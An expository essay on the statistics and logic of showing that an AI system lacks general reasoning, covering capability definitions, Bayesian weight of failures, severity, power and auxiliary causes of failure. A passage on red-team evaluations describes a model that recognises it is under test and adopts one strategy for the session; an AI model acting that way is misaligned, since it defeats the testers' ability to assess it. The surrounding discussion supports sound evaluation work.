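# Showing that an AI system lacks general reasoning: negative evidence and the selective reporting of successes and failures

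## What is claimed when a system is said to lack general reasoning

General reasoning is the ability to draw correct conclusions across unrelated domains, including about unfamiliar problems, using methods that are not specific to one kind of problem. A person who reasons generally can work out a seating plan and also find the flaw in a legal argument, without special training in either. People have argued over whether machines could do this since the first digital computers. The argument is now mostly about large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing and that companies then train further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Critics who hold that these systems lack general reasoning usually point to failed tests, which are negative evidence. The weight of this evidence depends first on what the critics are claiming.

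### Competence, performance and capability

Most later discussion rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Speakers make false starts and lose track of long sentences because their memory and attention are limited, so a recording of their talk is only indirect evidence of the rules they know. In AI testing, performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability that the testers hope to see.

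The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines, using examples from infants and a chimpanzee. Babies know that things fall, since they stared longer at objects that floated without support in experimenters' puppet shows, but they drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands. An obstacle like this, outside the ability under test, is an auxiliary factor. Chimpanzees may fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because Nim failed even with that obstacle removed, Firestone thinks we might feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. This cautious wording seems right,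 since the result comes from one animal.

For AI systems the usual word is capability: what a system can do under some stated configuration and budget, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. The configuration takes in the exact model version, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and the software around the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the idea a logical form. On the analysis that they attribute to most practitioners, a model $M$ can do $X$ if there is some set of background conditions $B$ in which it reliably does $X$ across a range of suitable questions:

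$$\text{able}(M,X) \iff \exists B\; R(M,B,X)$$

Here $R$ stands for reliable success. The definition requires reliability in order to exclude lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any answer that a good model produces, but nobody would say it is able to answer.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition than the existential one. It counts a capability as present only if average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. A model that solves a puzzle only when the prompt tells it to write out its steps has the capability under the existential definition but may lack it under the stricter one. People using different definitions can therefore agree on every observation and still disagree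 about whether the model can solve the puzzle.

Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show its best performance through tools, better prompts, more computation or further training. Further training is an awkward case because it changes the model. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, but they add that if very little training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

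### Why "cannot" claims more than "can"

Negating the definition turns "there is some" into "for every":

$$\neg\,\text{able}(M,X) \iff \forall B\; \neg R(M,B,X)$$

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can solve a problem. For routine sums, that means a run of right answers, but for a hard research problem a single correct proof is enough, since nobody produces pages of valid argument by chance. A claim that the system cannot solve the problem has to hold for every prompt, tool and budget, including those nobody has tried.

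Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that a system's successes set a lower bound on its capability but its failures do not set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. After a team put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

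Testers can cover a wider range of inputs than they usually do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes replacing handwritten prompts with a search for the input that works best, using the kind of optimisation that trained the model. A failure after such a search is much stronger evidence than a failure after three handwritten prompts. It is still not a guarantee, which Barnett and Thiergart ask for when writing about catastrophic risks. Someone deciding only what to believe can accept less than a guarantee, as Firestone does with Nim.

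The word "system" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a language model alone or a model with added software. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives an example involving Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Language models failed to coordinate in the game until developers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, after which they played reasonably well. The claim "It cannot play Hanabi" was therefore true only of the model without the added software.

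### Generality is itself a claim about every domain

So far $X$ has been one task. "It reasons generally" is a larger statement, because it ranges over domains $d$ as well:

$$\text{general}(M) \iff \forall d\; \exists B\; R(M,B,d)$$

Success in one domain does not establish general reasoning. Beating the best human Go players is no evidence that a program can reason about contract law. The denial of generality is $\exists d\; \forall B\; \neg R(M,B,d)$, which means that there is some domain $d$ in which the system $M$ fails under every configuration $B$. A critic therefore needs only one such domain, but it is hard to show by testing that the failure there holds under every configuration.

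The formula lets testers choose a different configuration for each domain, and an engineer who writes special prompts and tools for every new field may be supplying a good part of the reasoning. A critic can fairly reverse the quantifiers and ask for one configuration that works in every domain in the range, $\exists B\; \forall d$. That claim is stronger and easier to refute, since failure in a single domain is enough to rule out a configuration.

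"Every domain" must also be defined so that people could meet the standard, since no person reasons well about everything. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against being too quick to infer human-like abilities from a model's output, and also against holding models to standards that humans would miss. "Every domain" can therefore only mean most of a wide, specified range of domains. One failed puzzle does not refute a claim to reason generally in this sense, but a failure that recurs throughout a domain within the range does count against it.

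### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a system "doesn't really reason" can mean that it does no reasoning at all, reasons only in some domains, or reasons unreliably.

One claim is that the system does not reason at all, and that every correct answer comes from recall, surface patterns or luck. The best-known slogan for a view like this is "stochastic parrots", the name Bender and colleagues gave in 2021 to models that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Because the claim covers every domain and every configuration, a single success on a new problem would refute it if neither recall nor accident explained that success.

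The claim that denies generality is that a system reasons only in some domains. This claim is consistent with any number of impressive successes in those domains but implies failures in others, so its defenders have to specify the domains in which they expect the system to fail.

Unreliable reasoning can be measured by how often it succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by $P(q)$, the probability that a model solves task $q$ within a computing budget. Below a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold $\delta$, it is dependable, and in between, the outcome varies from one attempt to the next. A system that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. Where something can check the answers, as a proof checker can in mathematics, a larger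 budget therefore makes an unreliable reasoner fairly reliable at solving problems, but it does almost nothing for a system whose chance of success is close to zero.

An older result shows how the three differ. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a probable sentence and in 13% when it was an improbable one. The 13% is hard to explain if GPT-4 did no reasoning at all, since recall or luck would rarely produce an improbable sentence word for word. But the gap between the figures shows that accuracy depended on the probability of the answer, which is irrelevant to the decoding. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with that probability. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the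 evidence on what models understand.

A single wrong answer is not enough to distinguish between these claims. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and bases diagnosis only on patterns across many similar items, because a single error may come from ambiguous wording or from the scoring software misreading the answer.

### Successes need assumptions too

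A table containing only a test's questions and their correct answers would score 100% on that test but could not answer any other question. Test results alone are not enough to tell this table from a system with the ability being tested, so anyone who generalises from a high score is assuming something about how the system got it.

Milder versions of this problem are real, even though nobody thinks a language model is simply such a table. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who separates genuine Ming vases from forgeries without error, either because he has memorised these particular vases or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In their language model example, a user tells the model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it added the numbers. They propose varying the question.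 If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. They accept that no set of such checks fully settles how a model reached its answer.

How much we have to assume depends on the task. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table could easily hold all their sums. For ten-digit numbers there are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, so a good score on a random sample more or less rules out a table. Even then, the score applies only to the population the testers sampled. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from that set.

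### Turing on what machines will never do

Claims of inability are as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) collected several as "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who made these arguments granted that machines could do many things but said that nobody would ever build one to do X, where X might be to have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new.

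Turing observed that people who say a machine could never do some particular thing usually offer no support, and he guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had met. Those machines were ugly, served one narrow purpose each and were useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines must be like this. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limits to small storage, since a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote.

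Turing's argument shows that the induction is only as good as its sample, and that it fails when whatever limited the whole sample, in his case storage, stops being a limit. It does not show that any machine can do X, and it does not apply to a claim about one named machine that someone has tested thoroughly. Turing had a separate reason for caution about that kind of claim, which was that observers can watch a system for a long time and miss a rule that is there. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number.

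### From a slogan to a sentence that a test could refute

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) provides a template for turning slogans into testable claims, the "AI Capability Conjecture." The conjecture is that before long some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate, to some standard of correctness and quality, for some amount of money and under some degree of human supervision. Each "some" is a blank, and depending on how the blanks are filled, the conjecture can be weak enough to be hard to deny or strong enough to upend the profession if true. Two people who argue over whether AI "can do mathematics" have often filled in the blanks differently without noticing. Denying the weakest version means claiming that no tool will manage any such task at any expense.

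Tao complains that most of the public evidence leaves important blanks unfilled, partly because developers announce successes and not failures. He singles out First Proof as an exception. This independent project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In its second batch, experts refereed four systems' answers to ten problems. The systems were built on models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. Seven problems received at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This result settles the weak forms of the conjecture in mathematics. The seven successes are pooled across all four systems, so they do not give the success rate of any one system.

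The same treatment works on "AI cannot reason". "AI" has to become a named model on a given date. "Cannot" becomes a success rate under a stated configuration and budget. "Reason" becomes a family of tasks, and if the critic means that the model reasons in some domains only, there should also be a comparison family that it is expected to pass. One possible result:

> Model M solves at least 90% of 200 new eight-person seating puzzles with ordinary rules, but fewer than 50% of another 200 new puzzles that have the same length and number of steps but include one unfamiliar rule, which the puzzle states. Both figures are for the version on sale on 1 December 2026, at its highest reasoning setting, without tools and with up to $5 of computation per puzzle.

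Eight people can sit in a row in 40,320 orders, so guessing will not help. If M solves 100 or more of the unfamiliar puzzles, the sentence is false. It is also false if M solves fewer than 180 of the ordinary ones, but in that case M is poor at seating puzzles, and the odd rule may have nothing to do with it. Tools are banned because the claim is about the model alone, and a short search program would solve every puzzle. The test costs at most $2,000, and the best models of late 2026 may well refute the sentence. If the sentence holds, the critic has found a gap in one model under one configuration, but does not yet know whether a better prompt or ten times the budget would close it.

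## How much a failed test should count, with the arithmetic

A failed test counts heavily against an ability when a system with the ability would almost certainly have passed. If nearly every capable reasoner solves a seating puzzle, a model's failure on it is good reason to doubt that the model can reason, but if capable reasoners solve it only one time in fifty, a failure is almost no evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change.

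### The weight of a single failure

Write $A$ for the hypothesis that the system has the ability and $F$ for a failed test. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(\neg A\mid F)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid \neg A)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the failure if the system has the ability, divided by its probability if the system lacks the ability. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the failure lowers the odds that the system has the ability.

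Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, despite the common saying that it isn't. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about rationality, gives a short proof. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is a weighted average of its probability after a pass and its probability after a failure, so if a pass would raise it, a failure must lower it. The drop may be tiny, though, and the saying is right to that extent. For example, fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that no creature ever filled it.

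Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers strongly expected to find it. Paleogeologists seldom expect to find much, yet they argue from what is missing. Brewer thinks they are justified because a missing finding gives them a way to investigate the auxiliary hypotheses around their main one. The objection works against a rule with a cut-off at "strongly expected", but Bayes' rule has no cut-off and gives a mildly surprising absence a mild weight. Brewer's advice to investigate auxiliary hypotheses still applies to AI testing, where a surprising failure is a reason to check the test.

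### Five failures, and a format that hides the ability

Suppose we start undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that a system has some ability. A capable system would pass each attempt with probability 0.3, and an incapable one would never pass. The system fails five independent attempts. A capable system would do that with probability $0.7^5\approx0.168$ and an incapable one with probability 1, so

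$$P(A\mid 5\text{ failures})=\frac{0.5\times0.168}{0.5\times0.168+0.5\times1}\approx0.14$$

If there is also a 50% chance that the test's format hides the ability completely, for instance because it requires answers in a notation the system handles badly, a capable system fails all five attempts with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.168\approx0.584$. The probability that the ability is present then falls only to $0.584/1.584\approx0.37$. More attempts shrink the 0.168 towards zero but leave the first 0.5 unchanged, so the likelihood ratio stays above 0.5 and the final probability above one third.

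The table gives the probability, after longer runs, that the ability is present. Each calculation starts from 50%. In the last column, the capable system is very unreliable.

| Failures in a row | Capable system passes 30% of attempts | The same, with a 50% chance that the format hides the ability | Capable system passes 2% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| 5 | 14% | 37% | 47% |
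| 10 | 2.7% | 34% | 45% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 33% | 1.7% |

More attempts help in the last column, though slowly. In the middle column they stop helping after about ten, and the tester should change the format. If a second format has a separate 50% chance of hiding the ability, five failures in each format lower the probability that the system has the ability to 25%, while ten failures in the first format alone leave it at 34%. The gain disappears if whatever hides the ability in one format also hides it in the other.

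Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls a limit like this the evidential ceiling of a test, meaning the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. Kaur writes about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Harmful output corresponds to the ability here, and a run of attempts that produces none corresponds to a run of failures. In one of Kaur's cases, which closely resembles the hidden format, a model works out that it is under test and adopts a single strategy for the whole session. The testers then cannot learn more from all the answers together than they would from knowing which strategy the model chose.

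The number of attempts a tester can make also limits how much evidence failures can provide. Suppose the question is whether a system succeeds once in 100,000 attempts or once in 200,000. Even 100,000 failures in a row would multiply the odds on the higher rate by only 0.61, so someone who started undecided would still give the higher rate a probability of 38%.

### Why discrimination matters more than the number of attempts

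Incapable systems sometimes pass by guessing. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a capable system passes an attempt, and $q_0$ the probability that an incapable one does. The likelihood ratio for $n$ independent failures is

$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

The fraction in brackets measures discrimination, the test's power to separate capable systems from incapable ones. If it is close to 1, $n$ must be very large for the failures to change the probability much. In the five-failure example the fraction was 0.7. If the same problems were put into a multiple-choice test with four options, a guesser would pass 25% of the time. If the capable system still passed only 30% of the time, the fraction would be 0.70/0.75, and five failures would leave the probability that the system is capable at 41% instead of 14%. With a test that capable systems pass 90% of the time and incapable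 ones never pass, a single failure would leave that probability at 9%.

Kaur illustrates this with two ways of looking for harmful output. If a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the model being acceptable. A fixed list of prompts that each draw harm 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% from an acceptable one would need about 4,400 prompts, all failing, to produce the same shift. But a failed campaign is poor evidence if such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five of these failures together shift the odds less than one failure of the first campaign. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any published procedure.

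So a critic who reports that a model failed needs a rough estimate of $q_1$, which comes from giving the same test to a positive control, a reference system known to have the ability. If the control passes only 3% of the time, a failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models for safety work but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. A control can also mislead, because the system under test may fail for a reason that doesn't affect the reference. In that case the real $q_1$ is lower than the measured one, and the failures are weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

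### Failures that are not independent

Raising a fraction to the power $n$ assumes $n$ separate pieces of evidence. Test questions often come in families, written from one template or reworded from one original, and a system that fails one member of a family will tend to fail the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For families of $m$ questions whose results have correlation $\rho$,

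$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent questions that would be about as informative. A hundred puzzles written from four templates, with a correlation of only 0.1 inside each family, are worth about 29 independent ones. If the correlation is perfect, they are worth four. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model of the dependence itself where the clustering is serious.

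Testers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older model, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers could work out the rate per prompt but not per response. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial, and an independent repeat means starting again with no memory of the first.

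Feedback also makes attempts dependent on one another. The common measure *Pass@K* asks whether a model solves a task in at least one of $K$ fresh attempts. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes a measure in which the model gets feedback after each failure, and finds that the two can rank models differently. We therefore can't infer from twenty failed fresh attempts how a model would do in twenty rounds of revision, which is how people increasingly use these systems.

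### What a run of failures rules out

The five-failure example had another weakness. It compared a system that passes 30% of the time with one that never passes, and ignored the pass rates in between. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has long objected to this kind of comparison. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) borrows her opponents' example of someone who sees one white swan. The sighting refutes "all swans are black", and so favours "90% of swans are white" over it infinitely strongly, even though one swan hardly tests the 90% claim. Similarly, five failures favour "never passes" over "passes 30% of the time" by about six to one, but over "passes 2% of the time" by only 1.1 to one.

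Mayo's alternative is severity. Data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. For the claim that a system's success rate $p$ is no higher than some value $p_1$, the data that would expose it are successes. After $n$ failures and no successes, the severity with which the claim has passed is the probability that a system with rate $p_1$ would have succeeded at least once:

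$$\text{SEV}(p\le p_1)=1-(1-p_1)^n$$

After 20 failures and no successes, the claim that the system's success rate is no higher than 2% has passed with a severity of 0.33, which is poor. The claim that the rate is no higher than 14% has passed with a severity of 0.95.

Setting the severity to 0.95 and solving for $p_1$ gives about $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in 1983 for medical risks. If something has not happened in $n$ independent tries, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, asked surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications, and gave it for $n$ above 30. For smaller $n$ the rule's bound is slightly too high. After 20 failures it gives 15%, while the exact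 bound is 14%. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 straight failures.

Most published demonstrations that a model "can't do" something involve far fewer attempts than that, and they can miss a success rate that is low but still useful. A system that succeeds 2% of the time fails 20 tries in a row with probability $0.98^{20}\approx0.67$, but succeeds at least once in 200 tries with probability $1-0.98^{200}\approx0.98$. A critic who tries 20 times will therefore usually report that the system can't solve a problem, even though a user who can check the answers would very likely get a solution from it within 200 tries.

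A run of failures, however long, can justify the claim that an event's rate is below some threshold, but never that the rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5% fails to appear in 1,000 trials about once in 150 such experiments. It also examines the rule of stopping after enough consecutive failures to support "below 1%". An event with a rate of 0.5% meets that rule 22% of the time, and the conclusion "below 1%" is then correct, even though the rate is not zero.

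A Bayesian can also avoid considering only two hypotheses by spreading the prior over every possible success rate. The prior then matters a good deal, because the data contain no successes to correct it. The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior are both commonly used as neutral starting points, but after 20 failures the uniform prior gives a 4.5% chance of success on the next try and the Jeffreys prior gives 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends a prior that uses everything already known. For a language model, that would include its results on neighbouring tasks and the previous version's results on this one.

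### Planning a test that could show absence

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern hypothesis testing, insisted that people check it before interpreting a negative result. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, quote him calling it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test failed to reject it. He thought the situation would be very different if the test's power were, say, above 0.95. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) nonetheless found that underpowered experiments are widespread in natural language processing, and noted that they also exaggerate the effects they do detect.

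*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) gives a formal test. The tester fixes a threshold $p_0$ and assumes that the system's success rate is at least that high. The tester may conclude that the rate is below $p_0$ only if the number of successes is improbably small on that assumption. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% error rate, this takes 299 trials if none succeeds, or 473 in total if one does.

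A test that can show a capability is absent may still fail to do so. A system with a true success rate of 0.1% is well below the threshold, but it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, which would stop the tester from declaring the capability absent. A test needs enough trials that the tester can still reach that conclusion after an occasional success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The capabilities they tested for may well have been absent, but the evaluations had too few trials to show it.

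#### Stopping early

Trials cost money, and a tester can often stop before reaching a fixed number. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates the likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the ratio crosses one of two boundaries chosen in advance. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system succeeds 10% of the time or 1% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. The boundaries are then 19 to 1 in each direction. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio for the higher rate by $0.90/0.99$, so 31 failures in a row from the start end the test in favor of the lower rate. Each success multiplies the ratio by ten, which takes about 24 failures to cancel.

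Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives figures for a related problem, checking whether an AI agent's success rate has slipped from 90% to 80%. A fixed test takes about 109 trials. A sequential test takes 52 on average if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%.

The tester has to set the boundaries before the first trial. Someone who runs an ordinary 5% test after every trial, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, will be wrong much more than 5% of the time. The two schools of statistics disagree about whether the stopping rule affects the evidence. Mayo's opponents van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers hold that it doesn't, because the same results give the same likelihood ratio under any stopping rule. Mayo replies that results can then count as strong evidence for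 a claim they have barely tested, and proposes reporting severity alongside the ratio. If a critic states the stopping rule and publishes every trial, readers from either school can do their own calculation.

#### Many abilities at once

One domain in which a system fails under every configuration is enough to deny that it has general reasoning, so it is tempting to search many domains and report the worst. Some will look bad by chance alone. If a system gets 60% of questions right in every domain and is given five questions in each of 40 domains, the probability that it scores zero in at least one is about one in three. *EvalTree* (2025) automates this kind of search. It arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree of abilities and tests, at each branch, whether accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. It notes that a 5% error rate at each branch does not guarantee 5% for the whole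 tree, and leaves users to allow for this by adjusting the level. A weakness found by such a search is best treated as a suspicion to test again on new questions.

The same problem arises for someone certifying that several capabilities are absent. If ten capabilities are all present at exactly the threshold rate, ten separate tests at the 5% level will wrongly certify at least one as absent 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections, Bonferroni's and Simes's, which is less strict. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the required number of trials without a success from 299 to 528.

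*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines how far results in one domain can stand in for results in another. If the domains have nothing in common, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, and halving the margin of error quadruples it. If the domains overlap enough that one pool of questions covers them all, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of domains. The paper also proves that no finite sampling plan can, in general, distinguish a perfect system from a nearly perfect one, because the errors may be concentrated on a few inputs that nobody tries. By the same reasoning, random sampling can show that a system solves fewer than 1% of the puzzles in a large domain, but it can't show that the system solves none, because the sample may miss the few it can solve.

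### When a clean run outweighs a single success

One success outweighs any number of failures when the question is whether the system can do the task at all, because an incapable system passes only through some error, such as a leaked answer or a scoring mistake. If the chance of such an error is 1%, one success multiplies the odds that the system is capable by up to 100. An unbroken run of failures hardly lowers those odds, because a system that succeeds extremely rarely would very probably have failed every time too.

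The order can reverse for questions about how often a system succeeds. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model's success rate is $p$ with the hypothesis that it is half of $p$, after 520 prompts. The factors below come from Kaur's formulas.

| Higher rate $p$ | No successes in 520 | One success in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | favours the lower rate by 13.7 | favours the lower rate by 6.8 |
| 0.2% | favours the lower rate by 1.7 | favours the higher rate by 1.2 |
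| 0.1% | favours the lower rate by 1.3 | favours the higher rate by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | favours the lower rate by 1.03 | favours the higher rate by 1.9 |

The two columns give equally strong evidence when $p$ is about 0.13%. The clean run is stronger evidence above that rate, and the single success is stronger below it. Kaur presents the top row as a case in which a clean run outweighs one observed harm. This is a little misleading, because at 1% we would expect about five successes in 520 tries, so a single success is also evidence for the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions only when $p$ is below about 0.27%. The clean run therefore outweighs an opposing success only when $p$ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and even then both results are weak evidence.

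The two sides of an argument about reasoning may therefore both be right. If a system produces only one verified solution in 520 attempts at similar problems, that solution refutes the claim that it can never solve them. But the full record is also strong evidence for a success rate of 0.5% over one of 1%.

### A non-significant result is not a finding of no difference

Many negative claims rest on comparisons. A critic might report that a model did no better than chance, or that adding a reasoning step made no difference, because a statistical test found no significant difference. Such a result can mean that there was no difference or that the test was too small to detect one.

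Researchers on animal minds, who face much the same problem as AI testers, often treat a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles whose titles or abstracts made a negative claim based on a non-significant test. Of the 44 titles with such a claim, 37 (84%) stated that there was no effect. So did 63% of the result statements in abstracts and 41% of those in the results sections. Of 119 results correctly described as non-significant in the body of the article, 67 became "no effect" in the abstract. The spread of the $p$-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, was consistent with tests that had low power.

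Farrar and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may use "no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference" and expect readers to understand this. When authors drew conclusions about the animals themselves, 71% of the statements in abstracts had a qualifier such as "suggests". But a qualifier doesn't show how large an effect the study could have missed.

Mayo and Spanos illustrate the mistake with a character called Ms Rosy. She tests whether an average is above 12, using 100 measurements and treating any sample average above 12.4 as significant. The sample average is 12.3, and she concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, a result as low as hers would occur 84% of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The data do support the weaker claim that the true average is at most 12.63, which passes with severity 0.95.

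An equivalence test uses this reasoning. The researcher first states the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference beyond the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

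Suppose a model answers 58 of 100 two-choice reasoning questions correctly. This is not significantly better than chance on an ordinary test, but the 90% interval runs from about 50% to 66%, so the model's true accuracy could be nearly two thirds. To claim that the model performs at chance, a critic might set a margin of five points, and would then need the whole interval to lie between 45% and 55%. If the model really is guessing, the critic needs about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that narrow.

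*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out an audit of this kind for claims that a compressed version of a model performs as well as the original. The audit uses a margin of two percentage points unless the claim states its own. It labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the evaluation had fewer questions than an equivalence test would need, but it does not call any claim false. If the two versions answer separate sets of questions and accuracy is near 80%, each set would need nearly 6,900 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce this number considerably.

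*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example of how to report a null result. It examined whether training models to judge their own abilities changed which questions they could answer. After correction for multiple tests, 32 of 4,848 comparisons showed a change, all in coding. The paper warns that the other 4,816 do not prove equality, because 32 attempts per model version can miss small changes on a single question. It also reports that, across each set of 500 to 700 questions, the data exclude changes larger than about two to three percentage points beyond ordinary variation.

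## Ruling out causes of failure other than missing ability

Repeating a test does not help if its format hides the ability, so the tester has to check for such obstacles and remove them. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "auxiliary oversight" to mistakenly assume that a model that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. They observe that researchers often ask whether a model passed a test for the wrong reasons but seldom ask whether it failed for the wrong reasons.

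In their account, an obstacle is auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. It is usually easy to tell whether an obstacle lowers performance, but harder to tell whether it is independent. For example, writing a seating plan in an odd notation has nothing to do with working out who sits where, but keeping track of eight people at once may well be part of the reasoning.

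Millière and Rathkopf describe three reasons a model may fail at a task despite having the ability: extra demands in the task, too little computation at answer time, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. Unclear instructions and missing tools are common enough to check separately. It makes sense to check the easiest causes to fix first, starting with instructions and ending with the model's internal mechanisms.

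### Unclear instructions

A model that has misunderstood a question often gives a good answer to a different one. Suppose that *ab* changes to *ac*, and the model has to change *gh* in the same way. Most people move the last letter one step along the alphabet and answer *gi*, but *gc* is also defensible, because the last letter changed to *c*. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) found that 13% of the answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed a literal rule of this kind, while adults almost never did. Large changes in accuracy when the tester rewords the question are another sign of misunderstanding. Testers can address this with a clearer prompt, a few worked examples, and a separate question that checks whether the model has understood the task.

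Unclear instructions are a particular problem when testers compare models with people. In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" must agree with "man" and the verb "are" with "keys", despite the words in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models on difficult nested sentences like this. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the human subjects had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences without any introduction. In 2023 Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, as a substitute for the orientation people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the human subjects had seen.

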